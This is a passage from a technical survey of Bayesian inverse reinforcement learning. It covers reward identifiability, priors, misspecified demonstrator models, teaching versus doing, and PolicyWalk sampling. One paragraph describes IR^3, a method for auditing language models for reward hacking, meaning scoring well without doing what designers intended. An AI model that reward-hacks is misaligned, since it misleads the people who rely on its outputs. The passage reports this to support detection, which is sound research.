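The first line shows that Q* + c solves the Bellman equation for the new reward. That equation has only one solution, so Q* + c is the new optimal Q-value. In the second line, the factor exp(βc(s)) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

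The converse also holds. If two reward functions give the same Boltzmann probabilities with the same β, their Q-values in each state s differ by an amount c(s) that is the same for every action. The state values then also differ by c(s), and subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives the shaping formula. An equivalence class, the set of all reward functions that predict the same behaviour in the environment, therefore consists of one reward function and all its shaped versions.

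*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) states the same result in both directions for the entropy-regularised model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces the result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar and adds that it holds "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where the observer also learns nothing about rewards in states the demonstrator never visits.

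All of this assumes a demonstrator who sometimes errs. One who never errs reveals even less, because its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. In the two-room building, an observer can infer from a perfect demonstrator only that r(left) is at least r(right). If the demonstrator instead goes right 14 percent of the time and β is known, the observer can infer from the frequency of these mistakes that the difference is 1.

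### Bayes' rule inside an equivalence class

What this means for the posterior follows in a few steps:

1. The demonstrations bear on the reward function only through the policy, since the likelihood is a product of action probabilities.
2. All the reward functions in an equivalence class produce the same policy.
3. They therefore give any set of demonstrations the same likelihood.
4. Under Bayes' rule, reward functions with equal likelihoods keep the ratio of their prior probabilities.

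Within a class, then, the posterior keeps the proportions of the prior, however much data arrives. In symbols,

P(r|D) = P(class of r | D) × P(r | class of r)

Demonstrations change only the first factor. The second comes entirely from the prior.

The first step is the most open to challenge, since the rest follow from it by arithmetic. It fails if the observer has evidence besides the demonstrations, such as a direct measurement of the reward in some state or an explanation from the demonstrator. It also assumes that the observer has the right model of how rewards produce actions.

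The same argument applies beyond rewards, and statisticians worked out the general case long ago. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that a Bayesian can always analyse a model with unidentifiable parameters if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is one, but that the data leave the distributions of some quantities unchanged. Gustafson (2014), in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, treats problems in which the data confine the quantity of interest to a region but never determine its exact value. With unlimited data, a Bayesian ends up with that region and a distribution over it. The posterior for the identifiable part of the model shrinks to a point, and everything else keeps its prior distribution conditional on that point.

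*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a matching result for inverse reinforcement learning itself. As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior of its KD-BIRL method concentrates on the equivalence class of the true reward function rather than on the true function alone.

### The two rooms with unlimited data

Suppose the three rewards in the two-room building are independent under the observer's prior, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Suppose also that the observer knows β and has seen enough of the demonstrator's choices to know that r(left) − r(right) is exactly 1. The table shows what happens to five quantities.

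| Quantity | Prior mean and variance | Mean and variance after unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| r(left) − r(right) | 0 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| r(left) + r(right) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| r(left) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| r(right) | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| r(hall) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The sum of the two rooms' rewards and the reward of the hall are Poirier's quantities, whose distributions have not changed. The difference between the two rooms' rewards has gone from uncertain to certain. Neither room's individual reward is identifiable, yet the mean of each has shifted and its variance has halved.

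This happens because each room's reward is half the sum of the two rewards plus or minus half their difference, so r(left) = (sum + difference) / 2. Once the difference is known, only uncertainty about the sum remains. The variance of r(left) therefore stays at 0.5, a quarter of the variance of the sum, however much data is added. Florens and Simoni describe the general pattern, in which data can shift beliefs about an unidentifiable quantity if the prior links it to an identifiable one. Once the identifiable quantity is known, further data no longer change those beliefs.

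A change from prior to posterior therefore does not prove that the demonstrations determined the answer. The observer in this example ends up 76 percent sure that r(left) is above zero, and might report that the demonstrator probably likes the left room. If the prior standard deviation for the right room is 3 instead of 1, the same unlimited data give posterior means of 0.1 for the left room and −0.9 for the right. The observer now attributes most of the behaviour to a dislike of the right room, and the probability that r(left) is positive falls to 54 percent. With a standard deviation of 1/3, the means are 0.9 and −0.1, but the difference between the two rewards is 1 in all three cases.

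A hard limit on the rewards can make the posterior look even more informative. If the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, and r(left) is known to exceed r(right) by 1, then r(left) must lie between 0 and 1, because r(right) cannot be below −1. The observer becomes certain that the left room's reward is not negative, but this conclusion depends on the limit as much as on the behaviour. If the prior ran from −2 to 2 instead, r(left) could be anywhere from −1 to 2.

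### A prior with no limits

The flat prior over all real numbers that Ramachandran and Amir suggested avoids such limits, but it leaves the posterior improper, with an infinite total, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. In the two-room building the likelihood depends only on the difference d between the rooms. Up to a constant factor, the total of the posterior is

∫ P(D|d) dd × ∫ d(sum) × ∫ d r(hall)

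The second and third integrals are infinite because they run over all real numbers with nothing to make them converge. The first is also infinite if the demonstrator has only gone left, since the likelihood then approaches 1 as d grows. It becomes finite once the demonstrator has gone each way at least once.

An improper posterior has no mean and gives no probabilities. A contributor to the blog discussion *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) wrote that "there is no Bayesian inference" in such a case. In practice, software may not report the problem. A program that explores reward functions step by step will drift along the flat directions and print an average of the reward functions it visited. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments avoided this problem because they used a bounded uniform prior.

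Any proper prior fixes this problem, but a very wide one is hardly neutral. If each room's reward has a prior standard deviation of 100, its posterior standard deviation is still about 71 even with unlimited data.

### Reward scale and β

So far the observer has known β. If β is unknown, the observer also cannot recover the scale of the rewards, because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the rewards. In the two-room building, the observer can then identify only the product of β and the difference in reward between the rooms. If the demonstrator goes left 86 percent of the time, this product is 0.2, but the difference could be 1 with β = 0.2, 0.2 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.02. In a building with more rooms, the observer could still learn ratios of reward differences, for example that the demonstrator's preference for the first room over the second is twice as strong as its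 preference for the second over the third.

Putting a prior on β, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did, gives a proper posterior but still leaves β and the reward difference undetermined. Suppose β is either 0.2 or 1 with equal prior probability, the rooms have the standard normal priors used above, and unlimited data fix the product of β and the difference at 0.2. The posterior then gives a probability of 0.80 to β = 0.2 with a difference of 1, and 0.20 to β = 1 with a difference of 0.2. More observations will never change these probabilities, because they come from how densely the prior covers each explanation.

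Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. Van der Laan and colleagues set the temperature, 1/β, to one and express all rewards in the resulting units. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes the same convention. It is harmless for a single demonstrator with a constant β, but it becomes a problem when an observer compares people. A unit of reward then means something different for a careful person and a careless one, so someone who chooses erratically will appear to care less.

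The theorems above take the discount factor as known. Van der Laan and colleagues note that estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or another source of information.

### Restricting the reward function

The equivalence class is so large partly because the theorem allows any reward for any action in any state. Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depend on the state alone, and most shaping changes violate that restriction. In the hall, shaping adds c(hall) − 0.9 c(left) to the reward for going left and c(hall) − 0.9 c(right) to the reward for going right. These are equal only if c(left) = c(right), so the restriction removes one of the three free numbers in the two-room building. The reward of the hall and the general level of the two rooms' rewards remain free.

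According to Kang, rewards that depend only on the state are identifiable up to a constant if and only if no function c, other than a constant one, makes the shaping term the same for every action. The two-room building does not meet this condition, but it would if the demonstrator could also stay in the hall. Staying adds c(hall) − 0.9 c(hall), which matches the other terms only if c is the same in all three states. Intuitively, how often the demonstrator stays shows how it rates the hall against the rooms.

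So the restriction can be powerful, but it can also be false. Suppose the demonstrator likes both rooms equally, but the right-hand door is so heavy that opening it reduces its reward by 9 units. The demonstrator then behaves exactly as if the left room were worth 1 more. An observer who allows only state rewards will become increasingly confident that the demonstrator prefers the left room, and the data will never contradict this conclusion. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes a related error in which the observer's description of the state leaves something out, and the learned reward can then reflect the demonstrator's beliefs or constraints.

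Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2017 to learn the division between reward and shaping from data. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from a learner's, and writes the classifier's score as a reward part plus a shaping part. According to Kang's analysis, even when training succeeds completely, the score equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which contains no information beyond the action probabilities. The division is unique only if the reward depends on the state alone, the transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and training reaches the exact optimum.

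Economists more often supply the missing numbers themselves. In his well-known model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, Rust specifies the payoff from replacing an engine. Kang proves that knowing the reward of one such anchor action in every state is enough to determine all the other rewards. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' theorem, since n known rewards fix n free numbers. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this approach by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

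Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it can accommodate any observed behaviour. This is true for fitting the data, but the anchor can mislead anyone who then changes the environment. If the observer of the two-room building sets the rewards for going right and for remaining in either room to zero, the reward for going left comes out as 9. When the doors are swapped, a learner using this reward function goes into the wrong room. An anchor therefore needs a justification, such as a known price. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its target as the compatible reward that solves a least-squares problem. This gives statisticians a definite quantity to estimate, but it does not make the chosen reward function more likely to be the demonstrator's own.

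Another way to shrink the class is to build the reward from a few features. Suppose the left room has a window, the hall and the right room have none, and the reward is some weight times the presence of a window. The demonstrator's choices then identify the weight completely, but the observer has assumed in advance that the hall and the right room are equally good. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with rewards of this linear form, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrated trajectories. Their measure of error counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects the fit to behaviour. Combinations that leave behaviour unchanged count for nothing, so the error can be very small while part of the reward function is completely wrong.

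### Relying on the prior

A Bayesian can reply that a prior is meant for choosing within the class. If an observer has good reason to think that most states have rewards near zero, it would be wasteful not to use that information.

Gustafson's working paper *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011) tests how much it helps to have a distribution over the unidentifiable part of a model. One example is a medical trial in which some patients never take the treatment, even when assigned to it. No amount of data can show how those patients would have fared with the treatment, so the data can only narrow its average effect to an interval. In simulations, the Bayesian distribution over the interval typically gave the true effect about 12 percent more density than a uniform distribution did. However, Gustafson drew the true values from the same prior used in the Bayesian analysis,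 so the simulations show that a correct prior helps but not whether a wrong one would.

Even a correct prior may not improve decisions. In Choi and Kim's grid worlds, it made the estimated rewards much more accurate but did not reliably improve the planned policies. This is probably partly because it corrected parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in the same grid.

A prior can also make parameters identifiable by assumption alone. Florens and Simoni give an example in which the data depend only on the sum of two parameters, and a prior that requires the two to be equal makes both identifiable. They call this kind of identification artificial. An observer who simply declares the right room's reward to be zero does the same thing.

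It seems wiser to check how much the conclusions depend on the prior. The econometrics paper *Estimation Under Ambiguity* develops a formal method for this, in which the analyst considers all the priors in a neighbourhood of a preferred one and picks the estimate or decision with the best worst case across them. In the two-room building, raising the right room's prior standard deviation from 1/3 to 3 lowered the left room's posterior mean reward from 0.9 to 0.1. An observer who reports that range and the fixed difference of 1 between the rooms separates the prior's effect from the data's.

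### When the ambiguity does no harm

The strongest reply is that much of the ambiguity has no practical consequences as long as the environment stays the same. Along any trajectory, shaping changes the expected discounted return by

[c(s₀) − γc(s₁)] + γ[c(s₁) − γc(s₂)] + γ²[c(s₂) − γc(s₃)] + … = c(s₀)

Every term except the first cancels against its neighbour. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same for every reward function in the class.

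Van der Laan and colleagues build their method on this fact. To estimate how much better one policy is than another, they use the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy in place of the reward, without deciding which member of the class is the true one. This works in the two-room building, where always going left beats always going right by 9 under both the familiar reward function and the odd one with penalties of 0.76 and 9.76. The method also covers some changes to the building. If the builder bricks up a door, every remaining policy was possible before, so the comparison still holds. If the builder adds an action or changes where an action leads, the terms no longer cancel and the choice of reward function matters again.

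*IR$^3$* (2026) describes a method for recovering the reward that training has instilled in a language model, in order to detect reward hacking, which is scoring well without doing what the designers intended. The method treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, so the reward is identifiable only up to a constant for each prompt. An auditor can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but not of answers to different prompts. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) derives a similar limit for agents whose change in behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update: only the relative incentives within each context are identifiable.

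*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) offers a useful way to distinguish ambiguity that matters in new environments from ambiguity that doesn't. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent across all tasks if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment, even after a designer adds the same further reward to both. Equivalent functions, such as two that differ only by a constant added to every state, are different representations of the same preferences. Ambiguity about the hall's reward does matter, because that reward determines whether a learner should stay there when the building allows it.

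Adding a constant to the reward in every state leaves the best behaviour unchanged only if the agent cannot affect how long the rewards continue. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that the episode length must therefore be fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose the hall had an exit that ended the run, with no rewards afterwards. The agent would never leave if the reward were 1 in every state, but would leave at once if it were −1 in every state.

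## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Too little data leaves an observer with the right likelihood merely uncertain, but an observer with the wrong likelihood can become steadily more confident in a false conclusion, even when the model fits the data well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, so it always yields a well-defined reward function, whether or not that is the agent's own.

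### What the Boltzmann likelihood assumes

Under the Boltzmann likelihood, a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes people as "more likely to select higher-reward choices", a tendency that strengthens as the difference in reward grows. A demonstrator with β = 0.2 goes right 14 percent of the time if doing so loses 9 units, and about once in 8,100 runs if it loses 45. But people also repeatedly make mistakes that lose them a great deal. Under this likelihood, someone who puts off saving for retirement every month for thirty years appears not to care about old age.

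β is also the same in every state, so the demonstrator cannot be careful with some decisions and careless with others. The 2026 paper proposes relaxing this for systems that infer a reward from people's comparisons of a language model's outputs. Its method varies β between comparisons, which gives less weight to those that probably reflect a bias.

The formula uses Q*, so it assumes that the demonstrator knows the transition probabilities and plans perfectly over an unlimited future. Suppose ten visitors like the left room but rely on a floor plan drawn before the builder swapped the doors. All ten take the action left and end up in the right room. An observer who knows about the swap, and assumes that the visitors do too, will conclude that they like the right room. At β = 0.2, the odds for this false conclusion are about 66 million to 1.

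The demonstrator may also know more than the observer. If hospital records leave out something a doctor noticed at the bedside, the doctor's treatment can look like an error. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the demonstrator's actions optimal.

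As Rawat and Rust explain, an optimal agent generally has no reason to randomise, so economists interpret the apparent randomness in the formula as the effect of things that the agent sees and the observer does not. This interpretation leaves the action probabilities unchanged, but it changes how well an apprentice does compared with the demonstrator. If the moves to the right by the demonstrator with β = 0.2 are mistakes, it earns 7.7 on average, and an apprentice that always goes left does better, with 9. If the demonstrator goes right for good reasons that the observer cannot see, and these follow the extreme-value distribution that economists usually assume, it earns 9.76 on average, which is more than the apprentice earns.

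Even research that models human error usually assumes that the person's policy stays fixed over time, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). That paper instead studies demonstrators who are still learning.

### A wrong β in the two-room building

Suppose a demonstrator goes left nine times and right once. The observer considers two reward functions, (1,0), which favors the left room, and (1,1), which values both rooms equally, and gives them equal prior probability.

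| Assumed β | Probability of the record under (1,0) | Probability of the record under (1,1) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0358 | 0.00098 | 37 to 1 for a preference |
| 1 | 0.00012 | 0.00098 | 8 to 1 against a preference |

With β = 1, a demonstrator who prefers the left room almost never goes right, so the one run to the right outweighs the nine to the left. More data strengthens the wrong conclusion. If the true β is 0.2 and the demonstrator prefers the left room, they typically go left 86 times and right 14 times in 100 runs. An observer who assumes β = 1 then puts the odds against a preference at more than 10²⁴ to 1.

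The error is this damaging because the observer allows only two candidates. If the difference in reward can take any value, an observer who assumes β = 1 finds that a difference of 0.24 fits the ten runs best, while one who assumes β = 0.2 finds 1.22. Both correctly conclude that the demonstrator prefers the left room. The wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred reward, but *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition that the rescaled reward must fall within the observer's limits. An observer who assumes β = 0.02 would need a difference of 12.2, which is impossible if every reward must lie between −1 and 1.

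### How much error each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far real behaviour can depart from a standard model before the inferred reward is wrong. They define a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. The observer assumes a model f, while the demonstrator actually follows a model g. Given unlimited data, the observer finds a reward function that produces the observed policy under f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

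1. Whenever f(r₁) and g(r₂) are the same policy, r₁ and r₂ are equivalent.
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
3. Reward functions that lead to the same policy under f are equivalent, so the observer would have been safe with the right model.
4. f and g are different.

Two reward functions are equivalent in a particular environment if they rank all policies in the same order or, under a looser definition, if they have the same optimal policies. Which definition to use depends on what the observer needs.

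Under the stricter version, the Boltzmann model tolerates no error except a wrong β. This agrees with the two-room example once the scale of the rewards is free. Under the looser version, it tolerates any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability, such as one whose β varies from state to state.

Suppose a demonstrator in a building with three rooms goes to its favourite 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, even though it dislikes one of them much more than the other. Inference with the Boltzmann model correctly identifies the favourite but assigns the other two rooms equal reward. This error does no harm while the favourite is available, but if that room is closed, an agent using the inferred rewards will have no preference between the remaining two.

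Even the looser version excludes some reasonable behaviour. Skalse and Abate describe a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if every connection works. A traveller who allows for later mistakes may usually take the direct train, as a maximum-entropy demonstrator would. An observer using the 2007 likelihood would treat this as evidence that the direct train is the better choice for someone who makes no mistakes.

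The other results are mostly negative. The assumption that the demonstrator is always optimal is not robust to any error. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in environments where actions don't affect where the agent goes.

To measure errors in the inferred reward, Skalse and Abate replace equivalence with a distance between reward functions. It runs from 0 to 1 and is small when a policy optimised for one function does nearly as well on the other. They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a distance of at least 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, which they regard as very large.

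The two-room building shows how this can happen if rewards may depend on actions. Suppose the left room has a reward of −10 at every step, while going right incurs a one-time penalty and leads to a room with a reward of zero. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 calculates the discounted future losses in the left room as 80.9. A penalty of 81.4 for going right would therefore explain a slight preference for going left. But if the demonstrator's γ is really 0.90, those losses come to 90, so going right is better by 8.6 under the inferred reward function.

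A prior that favours small rewards would make this explanation improbable. The theorems describe the worst case, since a model counts as robust only if every reward function that fits is close to the true one. Skalse and Abate also prove that a policy very close to the assumed one can lead to a badly wrong reward, but the proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Making the model more accurate is therefore worthwhile, even though no standard model guarantees that a small error is harmless.

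### Separating values from irrationality

One response would be to infer the demonstrator's way of making decisions along with its rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They represent a person as a reward function paired with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if its planner turns its reward function into the observed policy.

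For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward. The observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even with perfect knowledge of the policy. For a demonstrator who always goes left, the compatible explanations include these:

- It likes the left room and chooses well.
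- It likes the right room and always makes the worst choice.
- It doesn't care about either room and goes left out of habit.

Unlike the ambiguity within an equivalence class, this problem can remain even if the observer watches the person in many environments. It also makes acting on the person's behalf risky. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

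A preference for simple explanations gives the observer little reason to reject the "habit" explanation, even if the second and third explanations both seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short addition to the program for the simplest compatible pair can apply the planner to the reward function to obtain the policy, then build a planner that always returns that policy. The "habit" explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation.

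The same reasoning applies to an agent that cares only about the next action and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to the program. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than these degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, both across and within cultures. The problem of opposite values does not depend on this conjecture.

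For a Bayesian, the argument concerns the likelihood. If the planner is unknown, the probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners:

P(π|r) = Σ_p P(π|r,p) P(p)

The observer cannot calculate this without a prior P(p) over planners. The 2007 model puts all its probability on one planner, the Boltzmann rule with a known positive β. In the two-room building, reversing the sign of β and swapping the rewards of the two rooms leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so no record of behaviour could establish that β is positive. The 2007 model and the gamma prior of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis both require it to be, which amounts to the sensible assumption that people tend to choose what they want.

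### Assumptions, models of bias and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they specify what counts as approximately rational behaviour or which reward functions are likely. They do not consider the problem hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The open question is how few such assumptions an algorithm needs to infer the rest from data.

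Some researchers assume a particular form of bias and infer its strength. Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Shah and colleagues used a more flexible planner that started out noisily rational and adapted to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this approach a promising first try, while Skalse and Abate report that it ran into considerable practical difficulties.

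*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who overlook parts of a scene. In its simulated road, ice makes a car slip sideways with probability 0.4, and hitting a parked car carries a 100-point penalty. A driver who ignores the ice drives straight across it. An observer who assumes full attention could mistake this for indifference to a crash. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and estimated those biases from the drivers' routes. The estimates were more accurate for a tendency to ignore traffic cones than for a tendency to ignore parked cars, because drivers in the model usually notice very important things regardless of their biases. All the drivers were simulated, and the method assumes that the observer knows the true rewards.

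In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The first was standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people plan over an unlimited future. The second replaced its planner with a mixture of planners that explicitly add up rewards over only a limited number of steps, with the mixture depending on the situation. They tested both methods on episodes held out of training.

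| | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted correctly, standard planner | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Actions predicted correctly, limited foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Correlation between the two inferred rewards | about 0.75 | 0.86 |

The standard planner predicted behaviour clearly worse than the limited-foresight method, but the two inferred similar rewards. Rewards from repeated training runs of the limited-foresight method correlated with one another at about 0.80 and 0.87, not much higher than the correlation between the two methods. This is encouraging for anyone using the standard model, but the methods share data and much of their design, so they may also share errors. Better prediction also doesn't prove that the inferred reward is better, since direct imitation predicted more actions correctly than either method (68.9 and 79.4 percent) without inferring a reward.

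Evidence beyond ordinary choices could help separate planning from preferences. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the same person under time pressure, which should shorten planning. If the person's goals stay the same, the change in their behaviour is evidence about how they plan. An observer can also ask people whether they think an action was a mistake. The answers are also behaviour, so the observer has to assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the values people report depend on the order of the questions. Even so, assuming people are usually sincere seems safer than assuming they plan perfectly.

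### Showing and doing

A demonstrator who knows that someone is watching may also be trying to teach. In an experiment from *Showing versus Doing* by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), participants moved through a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. The researchers told participants which colours were safe and asked half of them just to do the task. The other half also earned whatever points another person would win after watching them.

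The participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available. They also walked back and forth between safe tiles, returning to places already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. In a second experiment, with three possible goals, people who were showing the task took a path that pointed to only one goal on 1.82 of 3 relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing it.

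To model this, Ho and colleagues start with an observer who applies Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann likelihood. A teacher then favours demonstrations that would lead this observer to the right reward function:

P_show(j|r) = P_do(r|j)^α / Σ_j′ P_do(r|j′)^α

Here j is a whole demonstration, P_do(r|j) is the observer's posterior after seeing it, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. The probability no longer splits into independent factors for each step, because the value of each step depends on what the earlier steps have already shown.

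An example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows how a wrong model of the demonstrator affects the inference. An observer wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and at first considers both answers equally likely. If it is forbidden, people always take the pavement. If it is allowed, people who are only doing the task walk on the grass half the time.

| Observer's assumption | Chance of using the grass if allowed | Probability that grass is allowed, after seeing someone on the pavement |
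|---|---|---|
| Doing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Showing, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Showing, α = 2 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

An observer who assumes the person is teaching will conclude that the grass is probably off limits, because a teacher would probably have walked on it if it were allowed. If the person was just walking home, this conclusion is much too strong.

Milli and Dragan prove that if a person and a learner share the same goal, wrongly assuming that the person is teaching never gives a better result than wrongly assuming that they are just doing the task. Their argument needs only two facts. When the person is just doing the task, a learner who correctly assumes this does at least as well as one who wrongly assumes teaching. If the person starts to teach the first learner, the result stays the same or improves.

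Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of learner on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. The learner that assumed people were just doing the task did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people differ in how much they teach. But estimating how much each person teaches did not help, and Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still lead to worse inferences about their rewards.

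Ho and colleagues also found that a standard algorithm built for ordinary behaviour learned the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing. They had restricted the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive reward. Without that restriction, it could have wrongly assigned positive rewards to safe tiles that demonstrators walked back and forth on.

### Training the demonstrator

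If people do not fit the model, a researcher can also try to change how they behave. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that teaching people an algorithm's assumed preference model made their choices fit it more closely.

In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) gave ten novices visual guidance on movement, grasping and pacing in their demonstrations, while another ten practised without it. All the demonstrations used to train robots completed their tasks, but robots trained on the first group's later, unguided demonstrations succeeded 63 percentage points more often at moving blocks than those trained on the second group's. Two months later, without further training, the first group still had an advantage of 24 points on avoiding obstacles and 39 points on handling fruit. The robots copied behaviour and did not infer rewards,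 so the study shows that people can learn to give more useful demonstrations, but not that their rewards become easier to infer.

Training demonstrators is better suited to teaching a robot than to studying what people want in ordinary life. Recordings of past behaviour come from untrained people, and teaching people how to express a preference may change the preference.

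## Representing and computing the posterior

An observer with the right model of the demonstrator still has to compute the posterior, which almost never has a formula. In the two-room building, the probability of going left is an S-shaped function of the difference between the rooms' rewards. Multiplying this function by a normal prior gives a density whose integral has no closed form, so the observer has to compute it numerically. That is easy with three rewards, but a grid of 100 cells has 100 rewards, and trying only ten values for each would mean scoring 10¹⁰⁰ reward functions.

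Scoring even one of them is expensive. The prior applies to rewards, but the likelihood needs Q*, so the observer must first solve a planning problem for the candidate rewards. Suppose the hall in the two-room building has a third action, stay. The value of the hall is then

V*(hall) = max { 10 r(hall), r(hall) + 9 r(left), r(hall) + 9 r(right) }

Each term is the value of one policy and is linear in the rewards. Choi and Kim proved that Q* is always convex in the rewards, and smooth except at kinks where the optimal policy changes. A grid of 100 cells with four moves in each has 4¹⁰⁰ policies that pick one action per state, so planning algorithms have to search for the best one. In environments too large for a table, planning usually means training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this training can take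 hours and that a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move at random through the candidates and visit each in proportion to its probability. The visited reward functions are samples from the posterior. Their average estimates the posterior mean, and their spread shows how uncertain each reward is. The algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

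1. Lay a grid with spacing δ over the space of reward functions and pick a random grid point r.
2. Find the optimal policy π for r by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and improving the policy.
3. Pick a neighbouring grid point r′ at random.
4. Compute the value of every action under r′, assuming that the agent otherwise keeps following π.
5. If some action now beats π's own choice in some state, run policy iteration again, starting from π. If none does, π is still optimal.
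6. Divide the posterior density at r′ by the density at r. Move to r′ with probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay at r.
7. Return to step 3.

Suppose β = 0.2, the demonstrator has gone left three times, and the prior is uniform. The sampler is at a point where both rooms have reward 0.4, with "go left" as its current policy, and it proposes raising r(right) to 0.6. Going right is now worth 5.4 and going left 3.6, so step 5 finds a new policy. The probability of the three observed choices falls from 0.125 to 0.069, so the sampler accepts the move with probability 0.56. It would always accept the reverse move. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the sampler visits the second point 56 percent as often as the first, which matches the ratio of their posterior densities.

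Steps 4 and 5 avoid most of the planning. The values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards, so checking whether π is still optimal takes only a matrix multiplication. When the policy changes, the new one is usually similar to the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration find it.

Samples can represent a posterior of any shape, including one with several peaks or strong correlations between rewards. But PolicyWalk moves in small steps, so successive samples are nearly identical. Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples for a grid of only nine states.

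### How long the walk has to run

The walk's early samples depend on its starting point, so it matters how quickly that dependence fades. For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 4 shows that if R_max is at most of order 1/N, where N is the number of states, the walk gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps.

The proof uses a result by Applegate and Kannan about random walks on a grid inside an n-dimensional cube, with coordinates between −d and d. The number of steps is at most of order

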